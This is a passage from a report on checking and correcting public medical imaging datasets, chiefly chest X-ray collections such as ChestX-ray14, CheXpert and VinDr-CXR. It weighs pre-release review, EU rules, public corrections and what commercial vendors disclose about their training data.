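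In a trial with 5,000 patients from one hypothetical hospital, this method matched the two parts more closely than simple random selection did, except for very small groups. The exception arises because the categories form 9,072 possible combinations, more than the number of patients. Many patients are therefore the only one with their combination, and chance determines which part they go into. About three of the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients in the trial data would go into the withheld part, far too few to measure how well a model works for that group.

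Withholding the images stops developers from tuning a model to the test and prevents a copied dataset from putting the same patient in both training and test. But it does not make the test external. MIDRC balances the public and withheld images by hospital, so both come from the same hospitals, and a model trained on the public images can use the same hospital shortcuts on the withheld ones. To expose those shortcuts, MIDRC would have to report results for each hospital separately or withhold all images from some hospitals.

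NCCID records where each image came from, so it can support external testing. The benchmarking team removed all Leeds-area patients before training, which left 25 of the 26 hospital centres, and could then use a separate set of Leeds images as an external test.

### Checking documentation

PhysioNet's rules deal most directly with the gaps described in earlier sections. One or more specialists review each submission and reply within six weeks. They can accept it, reject it or send it back for changes. Makers must describe, where it applies:

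- who was included and excluded, and how many
- the devices that took the measurements
- any processing of the data
- how they produced the annotations and removed identifiers
- any use of a language model, with its version
- known limitations

Under PhysioNet's rules, the title of a derived dataset must make clear that it is derived, its page must link to the original, and its licence cannot be less restrictive than the original's. PhysioNet also recommends naming the exact version of the source. These rules would have stopped most of the anonymous copies of MIMIC-CXR on Kaggle if their makers had submitted them to PhysioNet, but nothing obliges them to do so.

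Once PhysioNet has published a dataset, nobody can change the files. Corrections appear in a new version with a note of what changed, and researchers can cite the version they used.

### The repositories in 2026

All four repositories still have public pages, but their work and their funding have shifted.

The Cancer Imaging Archive has published 287 datasets, which have supported more than 3,400 publications, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Powering Cancer Research*. The archive is still adding collections. In December 2025, it told users that some restricted images of head and neck cancer were temporarily unavailable because of new NIH rules on controlled access (The Cancer Imaging Archive, 2025). In May 2026, it announced a move to new infrastructure, partly to comply with NIH policy (The Cancer Imaging Archive, 2026).

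MIDRC had taken in 309,270 imaging studies and released 165,641 by January 2024, according to MIDRC (2024). If a fifth of the total was in the withheld part, roughly 82,000 studies were not yet in either the released or the withheld part. In June 2026, MIDRC reported that the collection was turning from COVID-19 to cancer and chronic diseases and had a grant to add data from two sites outside the US. In May 2026, NIH had begun looking for organisations able to support MIDRC's operations, according to G2Xchange's *NIBIB Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center* (2026). NIH's notice is a market survey and does not show whether the present arrangement will end.

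In November 2026, PhysioNet released a tool that checks a dataset for missing documentation and possible identifiers before its makers submit it, according to its *2026 News* (2026). In June, PhysioNet had warned that people applying to use restricted data faced significant delays because of staffing changes.

It is harder to tell whether NCCID is still active. NHS England lists the *National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* (2021) as an active data standard, but that status refers to the specification for hospitals' data and does not show that the database is still growing or accepting new users.

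### Why peer review of a paper is not review of its data

ChestX-ray14 and the Guangzhou images of children both came with peer-reviewed papers. Reviewers usually read a paper's text, tables and figures. They may ask whether the method is new and whether the results support the conclusions, but few download 100,000 images and look at a sample.

The conference paper on the NIH images described eight labels. The team later added six more, including emphysema, the worst label in the set, so the paper's reviewers had no chance to question it. Even if they had, the only sure way to find the fault would have been to look at the images, because the label agreed with the reports.

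The Guangzhou images appeared in 2018 with a paper in *Cell* by Daniel Kermany and colleagues, which was mainly about eye scans. They used the X-rays to show that the same method could work on another kind of image. Two physicians had graded the training images and a third had checked the test images, so the labels had more review than NIH's. The images were suitable for separating pneumonia from healthy lungs in small children. The reviewers had no reason to ask whether they would also make good controls for adults with COVID-19, which did not yet exist.

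Some journals specialise in papers about datasets, and their reviewers look more closely at the data, though how closely varies. In the published reviews of *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, one reviewer asked, among other things, that the text's similarity to other publications be kept below 10%. The other, Chris Armit, worked with the agreements that users must sign to get access, and commended the database's high rating for its descriptive information.

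### Standards a reviewer could apply

A reviewer of data could start from *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021), a list of questions for dataset makers about why they created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should and should not be used for, and who will maintain it. The questions also cover known errors and duplicates, and whether the data are a sample of a larger set. Garbin and colleagues answered these questions for CheXpert in 2021, two years after its release, and much of what outsiders know about how Stanford processed the images comes from their answers.

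Under the STANDING Together recommendations, which focus on patient groups, dataset makers should report who is in a dataset, how they recorded characteristics such as race, which groups are missing and which known biases could affect them. The recommendations also cover model developers, who should test their models on the groups most at risk of harm.

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist for papers about prediction models, but its questions about where the data came from apply equally well to datasets. Gibson and colleagues showed this with the stroke and diabetes tables from Kaggle.

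All three standards cover documentation, so a dataset's maker can meet them truthfully even when many of the labels are wrong. NIH could have answered every question about ChestX-ray14 without noticing the air under the skin in the emphysema images. A standard for labels would have to require someone to look at the images. For example, two radiologists could examine 50 random images for each label, and the maker could publish how often they agreed with the label. For the 14 findings and the normal images, this would take 1,500 readings, or 25 hours at a minute each.

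### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also know where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what biases or gaps the data have. Software that diagnoses disease from X-rays will usually count as high-risk, because an outside body must certify it as a medical device.

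Article 10 places the duty on the company that sells the software, not on a university that puts X-rays online for research or a person who copies them to Kaggle. The law could still affect these publishers indirectly, because a company wanting to use ChestX-ray14 would have to find out things about it that NIH never published.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules were to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later it proposed regulating such software mainly through medical device rules instead.

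The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since 26 March 2025, comes closer to a review of the data themselves. It will let researchers apply to national bodies for access to health records, and it creates a quality and utility label for the datasets they can request. The label covers documentation, provenance, completeness, accuracy, the population included and any changes to the data. The label will be compulsory for datasets that hospitals and other holders collected and processed with public funding, and optional for the rest. Most of the rules on research use apply from 26 March 2029, and those for some kinds of data from 2031.

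Data holders fill in the label themselves, but the national body can check labels and withdraw inaccurate ones. The regulation sets no minimum share of correct diagnoses, so an accurate label can still describe poor data. The regulation covers data that researchers obtain through the national bodies, not files that someone posts on a website.

### The case for mandatory review

A funder, a journal or a platform could refuse to support a medical dataset until a qualified person had checked it. The best argument for such a rule is that the worst faults found so far were cheap to find. If a fault affects a share *p* of the images with a given label, the chance that a random sample of *n* of them includes at least one example is

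1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of images with the fault | Chance that 50 images include one | Images needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
| 5% | 92% | 59 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 86% (emphysema) | over 99.9% | 2 |

A reviewer also has to recognise the fault. One chest drain in an image labelled pneumothorax would look unremarkable, and a radiologist would have to see a dozen before wondering what a model might learn from them. But most of the pneumothorax images contained drains, so a reviewer would have noticed the pattern quickly.

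Dataset makers are also better placed than users to find faults. NIH had the reports, the DICOM files and radiologists on site, while a computer science student who downloaded the images had none of these. If makers leave the checking to users, every research group has to repeat it with less information, and most will not do it. If a fault wasted one working day at each of 100 groups, the total would be 800 hours, compared with the 25 hours needed for two radiologists to look at a sample.

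A correction made after release may never reach people who already have the data, and copies on other sites keep the old labels. A written warning does not help much either, since the Cohen collection became popular despite having one. A check before release helps everyone who uses the data, including those who do not read the documentation.

These arguments are good reasons to require a few days spent checking a sample, a table of labels by source and a record of processing, but they do not show that every dataset needs three readers for each image or a centre like MIDRC.

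### Cost, delay and gatekeeping

Full-scale review is expensive. Chicago's Institute for Translational Medicine (ITM) described MIDRC as a $20 million centre when it began, and OpenGrants' *Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC) Year 3* lists a $15.04 million award for its third year. Most research groups could never raise that much. But these sums greatly overstate the cost of looking at images, because they also paid for computer systems and research projects.

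The delay is easier to judge from RICORD. A group that waited for RICORD's X-rays in 2020 would have had nothing to work with for most of the first year of the pandemic, and would then have received 998 images. But reading the X-rays probably took only a small part of the eight months before the first release. Dozens of other hospitals were still negotiating data agreements when Tsai and colleagues wrote their paper, and RSNA had deliberately chosen four that had already signed one. RSNA also released the images through The Cancer Imaging Archive first because MIDRC's own system was not ready, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *NCI's Cancer Imaging Archive shares COVID-19 imaging data for researchers*.

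Outside an emergency, six weeks is a reasonable wait for PhysioNet to review a dataset that people will use for ten years. But reviewers might not keep up if every dataset had to go through them. The Cancer Imaging Archive has published about 18 datasets a year since 2010, and the first priority from its 2025 strategy workshop was to speed up submissions by expanding its capacity to process them. A universal rule would require many more reviewers or a much shorter check.

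Small size is more of a drawback for training than for testing. A model needs many examples of a rare disease, and 361 patients cannot provide them. For testing, a few hundred patients with reliable labels are often more useful than 20,000 with doubtful ones. Dataset makers can offer both size and reliable labels, as Stanford did with CheXpert by releasing a large set with labels extracted from reports and a small set read by radiologists.

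A repository that reviews data can also refuse them. At The Cancer Imaging Archive, an advisory group of staff from the National Cancer Institute and the laboratory that runs the archive turns down datasets partly according to the resources available. It ranks proposals by how well they fill gaps in current research, according to the Frederick National Laboratory's *Cancer Imaging Informatics Laboratory*. These criteria are reasonable for an archive with limited staff, but if the same group decided whether a dataset could be published anywhere, a hospital in a poor country might never get to publish its images of a disease that few researchers study.

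Restrictions on users raise a similar worry. People who want NCCID data must apply to a committee that includes at least four scientific and four technology advisers. Research groups affiliated with a hospital can apply only if their hospital already contributes images, according to NHSX's *National COVID-19 Chest Image Database (NCCID)*. The rule rewards hospitals for taking part but also keeps out some of the people most likely to find errors. Mandatory review doesn't require restricting users. The Cancer Imaging Archive checks data before release and still prefers datasets that anyone can download without an application.

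### Whether reviewed data yield better models

There is little direct evidence that reviewing data before release leads to better models, though advocates of review often assume it does. *Artificial intelligence in respiratory pandemics*, a literature review on COVID-19 and similar diseases, attributes the unreliability of early algorithms mainly to a lack of high-quality data and says that they improved as data became available. It mentions RICORD and a French collection of 10,735 CT scans. The improvement cannot be credited to review alone, because the later datasets were larger as well as better checked, and researchers had learned from two years of mistakes.

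Studies that use reviewed collections rarely compare them with unreviewed ones. A benchmark of COVID-19 models on NCCID, for example, compared types of network. Some of those networks had first trained on CheXpert, whose labels were mined from reports, so they learned from both reviewed and unreviewed data.

The Stanford experiments on labels come closest to a test. In those experiments, better training labels brought only modest gains, and a model trained on labels extracted from radiology reports still beat individual radiologists on some findings. This suggests that reviewers' time is better spent on test labels than on training labels.

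A fair test of review would compare two versions of one dataset, one with its original labels and one with labels corrected by reviewers. Researchers would train the same type of network on each version and test both on patients from another hospital, using labels from radiologists who took no part in the review. They would also need to record the reviewers' hours, since the money might have done more good if spent on additional images. ChestX-ray14 would be a suitable dataset. One radiologist could relabel its roughly 2,500 emphysema images in about a week, and the test would then show how much a model gains when a single known fault is corrected.

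## Releasing first and correcting in public

The alternative to checking a dataset before release is to publish it, let other people find the faults, and then correct them. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert are good tests of this approach because both came out before 2020 and several groups have since tried to repair them.

### The argument for open release

When NIH announced its dataset in 2017, it promised researchers around the world free access. It hoped they would teach computers to confirm radiologists' findings, and perhaps to notice what radiologists had overlooked. *VinDr-CXR*, which describes a later dataset from Vietnam, calls large, open and high-quality data the key to bringing medical AI into hospitals.

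*The Role of Publicly Available Data in MICCAI Papers* (2019), which covers five years of a leading medical imaging conference, argues that public data let a group check or extend a result without first collecting its own dataset. Papers based on public data also attracted roughly 60% more citations than papers based on private data, after allowing for open access and released code. Yet only 12% of radiology articles share their primary data, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology's reproducibility problem is bigger than open access*.

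The best argument for open release is that outsiders found the faults because they could open the files. Oakden-Rayner could look at the emphysema images without NIH's permission. Private collections can have similar faults, such as the reversed greys that Zech and colleagues found in Mount Sinai's emergency scans, but only people with access can find them. Any list of known faults will therefore make public datasets look worse than private ones.

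Outside scrutiny is a good reason to release data but a weak reason to skip a check beforehand, because outsiders can examine a dataset just as freely if its makers have already looked at 50 images per label. It is an argument against review only where review would stop the release or delay it for a long time, as it might have with the first COVID-19 images.

Supporters also argue that flawed data are good enough for training. Rafferty and Rajan, who are otherwise critical of the public datasets, agree that models can learn from labels this noisy, though errors in test labels remain a problem.

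### Four corrections

| Correction | Made by | Images | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia annotations, 2018 | RSNA | About 30,000 from NIH | Radiologists drew boxes around possible pneumonia |
| Adjudicated labels, 2019 | Google Health | 4,374 from NIH | Panels of radiologists labelled four findings |
| CheXbert and VisualCheXbert, 2020–2021 | Stanford | Up to 223,414 (CheXpert's training set) | New software relabelled the reports |
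| Datasheet, 2021 | Florida Atlantic University and Stanford | All 224,316 in CheXpert | Documentation only |

RSNA made its annotations for a contest in 2018. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, call the pneumonia only "possible" because an image alone cannot confirm it. The annotations replaced diagnoses taken from reports with boxes that show where the finding is in the image.

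Google's project shows how mined labels and expert labels can work together. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, describe models for pneumothorax, fractures, airspace opacities, and nodules or masses. The team chose findings that a radiologist can judge reasonably well from the image alone. It used the NIH images and a larger private collection from Apollo Hospitals in India, and labelled them in three ways:

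1. Software extracted labels from the reports of more than 560,000 Apollo images, for training.
2. Radiologists looked at about 37,000 images from the two collections, to reduce the effect of the software's errors.
3. Three radiologists reviewed every image in the final tuning and test sets. They settled disagreements in an anonymous online discussion, so that nobody would defer to a senior colleague.

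Through discussion, the panels often kept a difficult finding that only one of the three panel members had noticed at first and that a majority vote would have dropped. Google then released the panels' labels for the NIH images, 2,412 for training and validation and 1,962 for testing.

The models matched radiologists on all four findings. This result supports the claim that imperfect labels are good enough for training, provided the test labels are sound. It does not show how well mined labels work alone, because the team also trained on images that radiologists had checked.

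Even with better labels, the two collections were not comparable. The same radiologists detected about 79% of pneumothoraces in the NIH images and 52% in the Apollo images. Steiner and Shetty suggest that the Apollo cases were harder. Chest drains may have helped the radiologists spot pneumothoraces in the NIH images, as they help models.

For ten of ChestX-ray14's 14 findings, neither project supplied a direct replacement, so anyone who wants results for the full list still has to use the old labels. Neither covered emphysema, which had the worst labels. Google combined nodules with masses and added fractures, which NIH had never labelled. Outsiders could not run better software on the reports because NIH had not released the reports.

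CheXpert's makers were in a better position because they had the reports. According to Garbin and colleagues, some of the original team helped write CheXbert. In the earlier experiments on training labels, CheXbert's more accurate reading brought no benefit, while VisualCheXbert brought a moderate one. Stanford later released the reports in an enlarged version, CheXpert Plus. It also has fields for race and insurance, which Lotfinia and colleagues needed to compare racial groups.

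Garbin and colleagues compiled the datasheet mainly from the original paper, the dataset's website and the labelling software's online repository. It contains a mistake (the text counts eleven diseases among the labels and then lists twelve), but its tables are useful. They show that the public validation set of 234 images has only eight with pneumonia, eight with pneumothorax, one with a lung lesion and none with a fracture. A model that found six of the eight pneumothoraces would have a measured sensitivity of 75%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. A user who reads the table will know not to choose a pneumothorax model based on its results on that set.

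### VinDr-CXR

Seventeen radiologists labelled the 18,000 chest X-rays in VinDr-CXR before its release. The images came from more than 100,000 X-rays collected from two Vietnamese hospitals between 2018 and 2020. Software first removed images that showed other body parts, were of poor quality or had the wrong orientation. The radiologists then drew boxes around 22 kinds of abnormality and recorded whether each image as a whole suggested any of six diseases. Three radiologists independently labelled each of the 15,000 training images, and five agreed on the labels for each of the 3,000 test images.

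That makes 60,000 readings. At one minute each, they would take 1,000 hours, or about 59 hours per radiologist, though drawing boxes probably takes longer. The makers released the images on PhysioNet as DICOM files, so users can choose their own window and contrast.

This is much more expert labelling than either correction of ChestX-ray14 provided in its final test sets, and users did not have to find it in a separate file. But it made the dataset smaller, and the makers published less than a fifth of the X-rays they had collected. They could have released more by mixing mined and expert labels, as Stanford did.

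The carefully labelled VinDr-CXR dataset still attracted users. Its paper had almost 100 citations after a year, according to the dataset's makers. But developers who want a large training set still get most of their images elsewhere. The first training stage of *CXR-LLaVA* (2025), a model that answers questions about chest X-rays, included 14,314 images from VinDr-CXR, 152,983 from CheXpert and 70,671 from NIH.

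### A review that keeps changing

A public correction doesn't help people who haven't heard of it. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) point out in *In the Picture* that the CheXpert dataset does not link to its datasheet, which some of the dataset's makers helped write. They distinguish two ways in which a dataset can change. Its makers may update the files, or other people may discover wrong labels or shortcuts in files that have stayed the same. The original documentation does not usually include those discoveries.

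They propose a living review, which its contributors would keep updating after publication. It has three parts:

1. An overview paper, with new versions at regular intervals.
2. A document for each dataset on Zenodo, a public research archive. Small teams would write these and record new annotations, biases and shortcuts.
3. A database that links each dataset to later papers and gives the type of link, such as whether a paper used the dataset or extended it.

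The first version of the database links 16 datasets of chest X-rays and skin images to 24 additions and findings. Someone who looks up CheXpert can find the paper that introduced it, the datasheet, and Larrazabal and colleagues' study of sex imbalance. The proposal came out of a year of online seminars and a workshop with about 50 people, including clinicians and researchers from industry.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet checks whether contributions are accurate. A mistaken report of a shortcut could therefore spread just as a mistaken label could. They also say they cannot maintain the review forever and will need other researchers to contribute. Several of them doubted in earlier work on Kaggle and Hugging Face that volunteers could do this kind of job, and that doubt seems to apply here too.

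A researcher who goes straight to a download page won't see the review in a database on another site, so the most valuable step would probably be for dataset makers to link to the review. Lung-screening CT has a similar problem. According to *Annotating anatomy and pathology in the National Lung Screening Trial* (2026), annotations that had been public for a year or more were still poorly integrated with the image archive. One set used a file format with no standard way to link an outline to its scan.

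### Whether users adopt the corrections

Scopus, a citation index, lists 334 citations of Shih and colleagues' paper on the RSNA annotations. But people can cite a dataset without using it, and some used this one for a different purpose. COVIDx, for example, includes RSNA images as controls for COVID-19, which created a new problem.

Researchers who study shortcuts seek out additional labels. Sourget et al. and Pedersen et al. used the NEATX chest drain annotations. Zhao et al. (2026) used them too, along with CheXlocalize, which outlines findings in CheXpert images.

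Ordinary model development has changed less. According to Rafferty and Rajan, researchers often test models only against the automated labels supplied with the public datasets. Rafferty and Rajan did this themselves in a 2025 comparison of seven networks, scoring pneumothorax on ChestX-ray14 against NIH's mined labels six years after Google had published better ones for some of the images.

Research groups had understandable reasons to keep using the labels everyone else used. Google's labels cover less than 4% of ChestX-ray14, and the other three datasets had no labels from the same panels. A group that switches to corrected labels can also no longer compare its score with those in older papers.

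Corrected labels do not affect some newer models, which learn to write reports from the text of radiologists' reports. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (2026) surveys 14 such models, 11 of which trained only on chest X-rays, mainly from MIMIC-CXR. If a radiologist's report leaves out an enlarged heart, relabelling the image does not add it to the text.

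Old versions also stay in use. *The Effect of Simulated Dose Reduction on the Performance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained on version 2.0.0 of MIMIC-CXR and version 0.4 of MIMIC-IV, the accompanying hospital records. The work may have begun before later versions came out, and using the older ones may not have affected the result. Readers can still tell which files the team used, because PhysioNet numbers its versions and the paper reports them.

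These examples suggest that few studies outside research on data quality use corrected labels, but they are too few to give a rate, and nobody seems to have counted. It would not be hard to check whose labels were used in 100 recent papers that test pneumothorax models on ChestX-ray14. If adoption is low, public correction prevents much less damage than its supporters hope, which strengthens the case for looking for easily found faults before release.

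### What makers of commercial products disclose

The case for open data depends partly on the alternative. Companies that sell chest X-ray software mostly train it on private images, so outsiders have to trust the companies' descriptions of the data. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026), a September study of two products, identifies them only as A and B and relies on the manufacturers' descriptions of the training data. One manufacturer reported more than 300,000 X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, and the other reported about 4 million annotated by radiologists.

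Both accounts may be true, but NIH also told users that its labels were more than 90% accurate. Oakden-Rayner could test that claim by opening the images, while no outsider can open the two companies' images.

Companies vary in how much they disclose about their training data. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* reports that Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a product designed for adults, was trained on 262,445 frontal X-rays, of which 146,679 were normal. Milvue, a French company, trained its software on more than 600,000 chest and bone X-rays but has not published exactly which patients they came from. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports that 8.2% came from children aged 12 or under, a figure obtained only by writing to the company. This matters because Milvue sells the software for use in children.

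Reviews of whole markets find similar gaps. A January 2026 study of AI software approved in Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, found no product with complete demographic information and none with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Only three products (15%) had results for different makes of scanner. In Europe, *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) found that seven of 14 certified products had no public information about their training data. Only two named the makers of the scanners that produced the images, and neither gave the scanner models. Both reviews cover other scans as well as chest X-rays.

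*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined public summaries for 691 devices cleared in the United States, 531 of them in radiology. Only 4.5% of the summaries gave patients' demographics, and 18.4% gave the study sites. Companies may tell the regulator more than these summaries contain, so missing information in a summary does not prove that nobody checked.

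Public datasets are often poorly documented, however. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review that found major gaps in the documentation of more than 75% of the COVID-19 datasets that AI developers reused most often. Unlike private data, public data allows users to examine the images and fill in some of the gaps themselves.

A hospital can still test a commercial product on its own patients without seeing the training data. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, reports a comparison of seven products on chest X-rays from 5,235 patients, in which sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Different thresholds may explain part of this range. A hospital can use such a test to decide which product to avoid, but not to find out whether a weak product was trained on wrong labels or too few small tumours.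 The company may be the only one able to find that out.

Some products also use public data. A Brazilian triage system described in *External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Triaging System for Chest X-Rays* was trained on 275,399 images, including some from ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. Radiologists reviewed and annotated the images before training. A careful developer would use a flawed dataset this way, but other users benefit only if the developer publishes the new labels.

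None of this shows that private training data are as flawed as the public datasets. A company can afford to pay radiologists, and it loses customers if its product fails. But because private data are secret, nobody can use their good reputation as an argument against releasing imperfect public data.

### Between full review and unrestricted release

Dataset makers can open access in stages. Anyone can download ChestX-ray14, but CheXpert requires users to register, PadChest requires them to request access, and MIMIC-CXR requires them to complete training and sign an agreement. Registration helps protect privacy and also lets the makers contact users when somebody finds a fault.

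Dataset creators could also give a new dataset to a small group of testers before opening it to everyone. If each of 20 research groups had a 10% chance of noticing the air under the skin in images labeled emphysema, there would be an 88% chance that at least one group noticed it. That assumes the groups work independently and have different blind spots. Twenty groups of computer scientists might all miss it, so including one radiologist would help more than adding another ten groups.

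Hospitals sometimes release a dataset in stages without planning to. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) used five hospital collections that its team could not share. One of these was TAIX Ray, which its hospital has since published under an open licence.

Withholding the test images, as MIDRC does, solves a different problem, which is that models may have been trained on the images used to test them. Six models that combine images and text did badly on 247 public X-rays from Japan, but researchers could not tell whether the models had been trained on those images, according to AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays*. A team led by Kicky van Leeuwen avoided this problem by testing seven commercial lung nodule products on confidential images. Oxipit, which makes one of the seven, says vendors had no control over the data. The team can use the same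 images again when companies update their software.

Secrecy also lets mistakes persist, because outsiders cannot find wrong labels in a test set they cannot see. The organisers could publish each test set when they replace it, so that others could check past results without seeing the next set.

Version numbers let users trace corrections, but most people will probably download whatever the main link offers. Dataset makers could therefore make the corrected labels the default and keep the originals as an older version for anyone who needs to reproduce an earlier result. This would get more people to use the corrected labels than another paper about label errors would, because they wouldn't have to search for a separate file.

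Labels should be published with a record of who made them. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard with 22 items, including each annotator's credentials, the date of annotation and any quality review. A dataset gets full marks for an item only if software can read it, and half marks if a user has to find it in a paper. Like the other documentation standards, it does not establish whether a label is right. At least some of this information can be added to older datasets. In RSNA's online catalogue, the structured record of Shih and colleagues' annotations is dated November 2025, seven years after the contest.

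If nobody can repair a fault, a dataset's makers can publish a withdrawal notice. Unlike Kaggle's error page for the supposed stroke photographs, a useful notice would name the affected files and explain what was wrong with them. It would stay at the dataset's old address. A notice could also withdraw a single label. For example, NIH could mark "emphysema" as unreliable on about 2,500 images and leave everything else in place, which would take far less work than relabelling the images. Copies on Kaggle would keep the old label until the people who uploaded them changed it.
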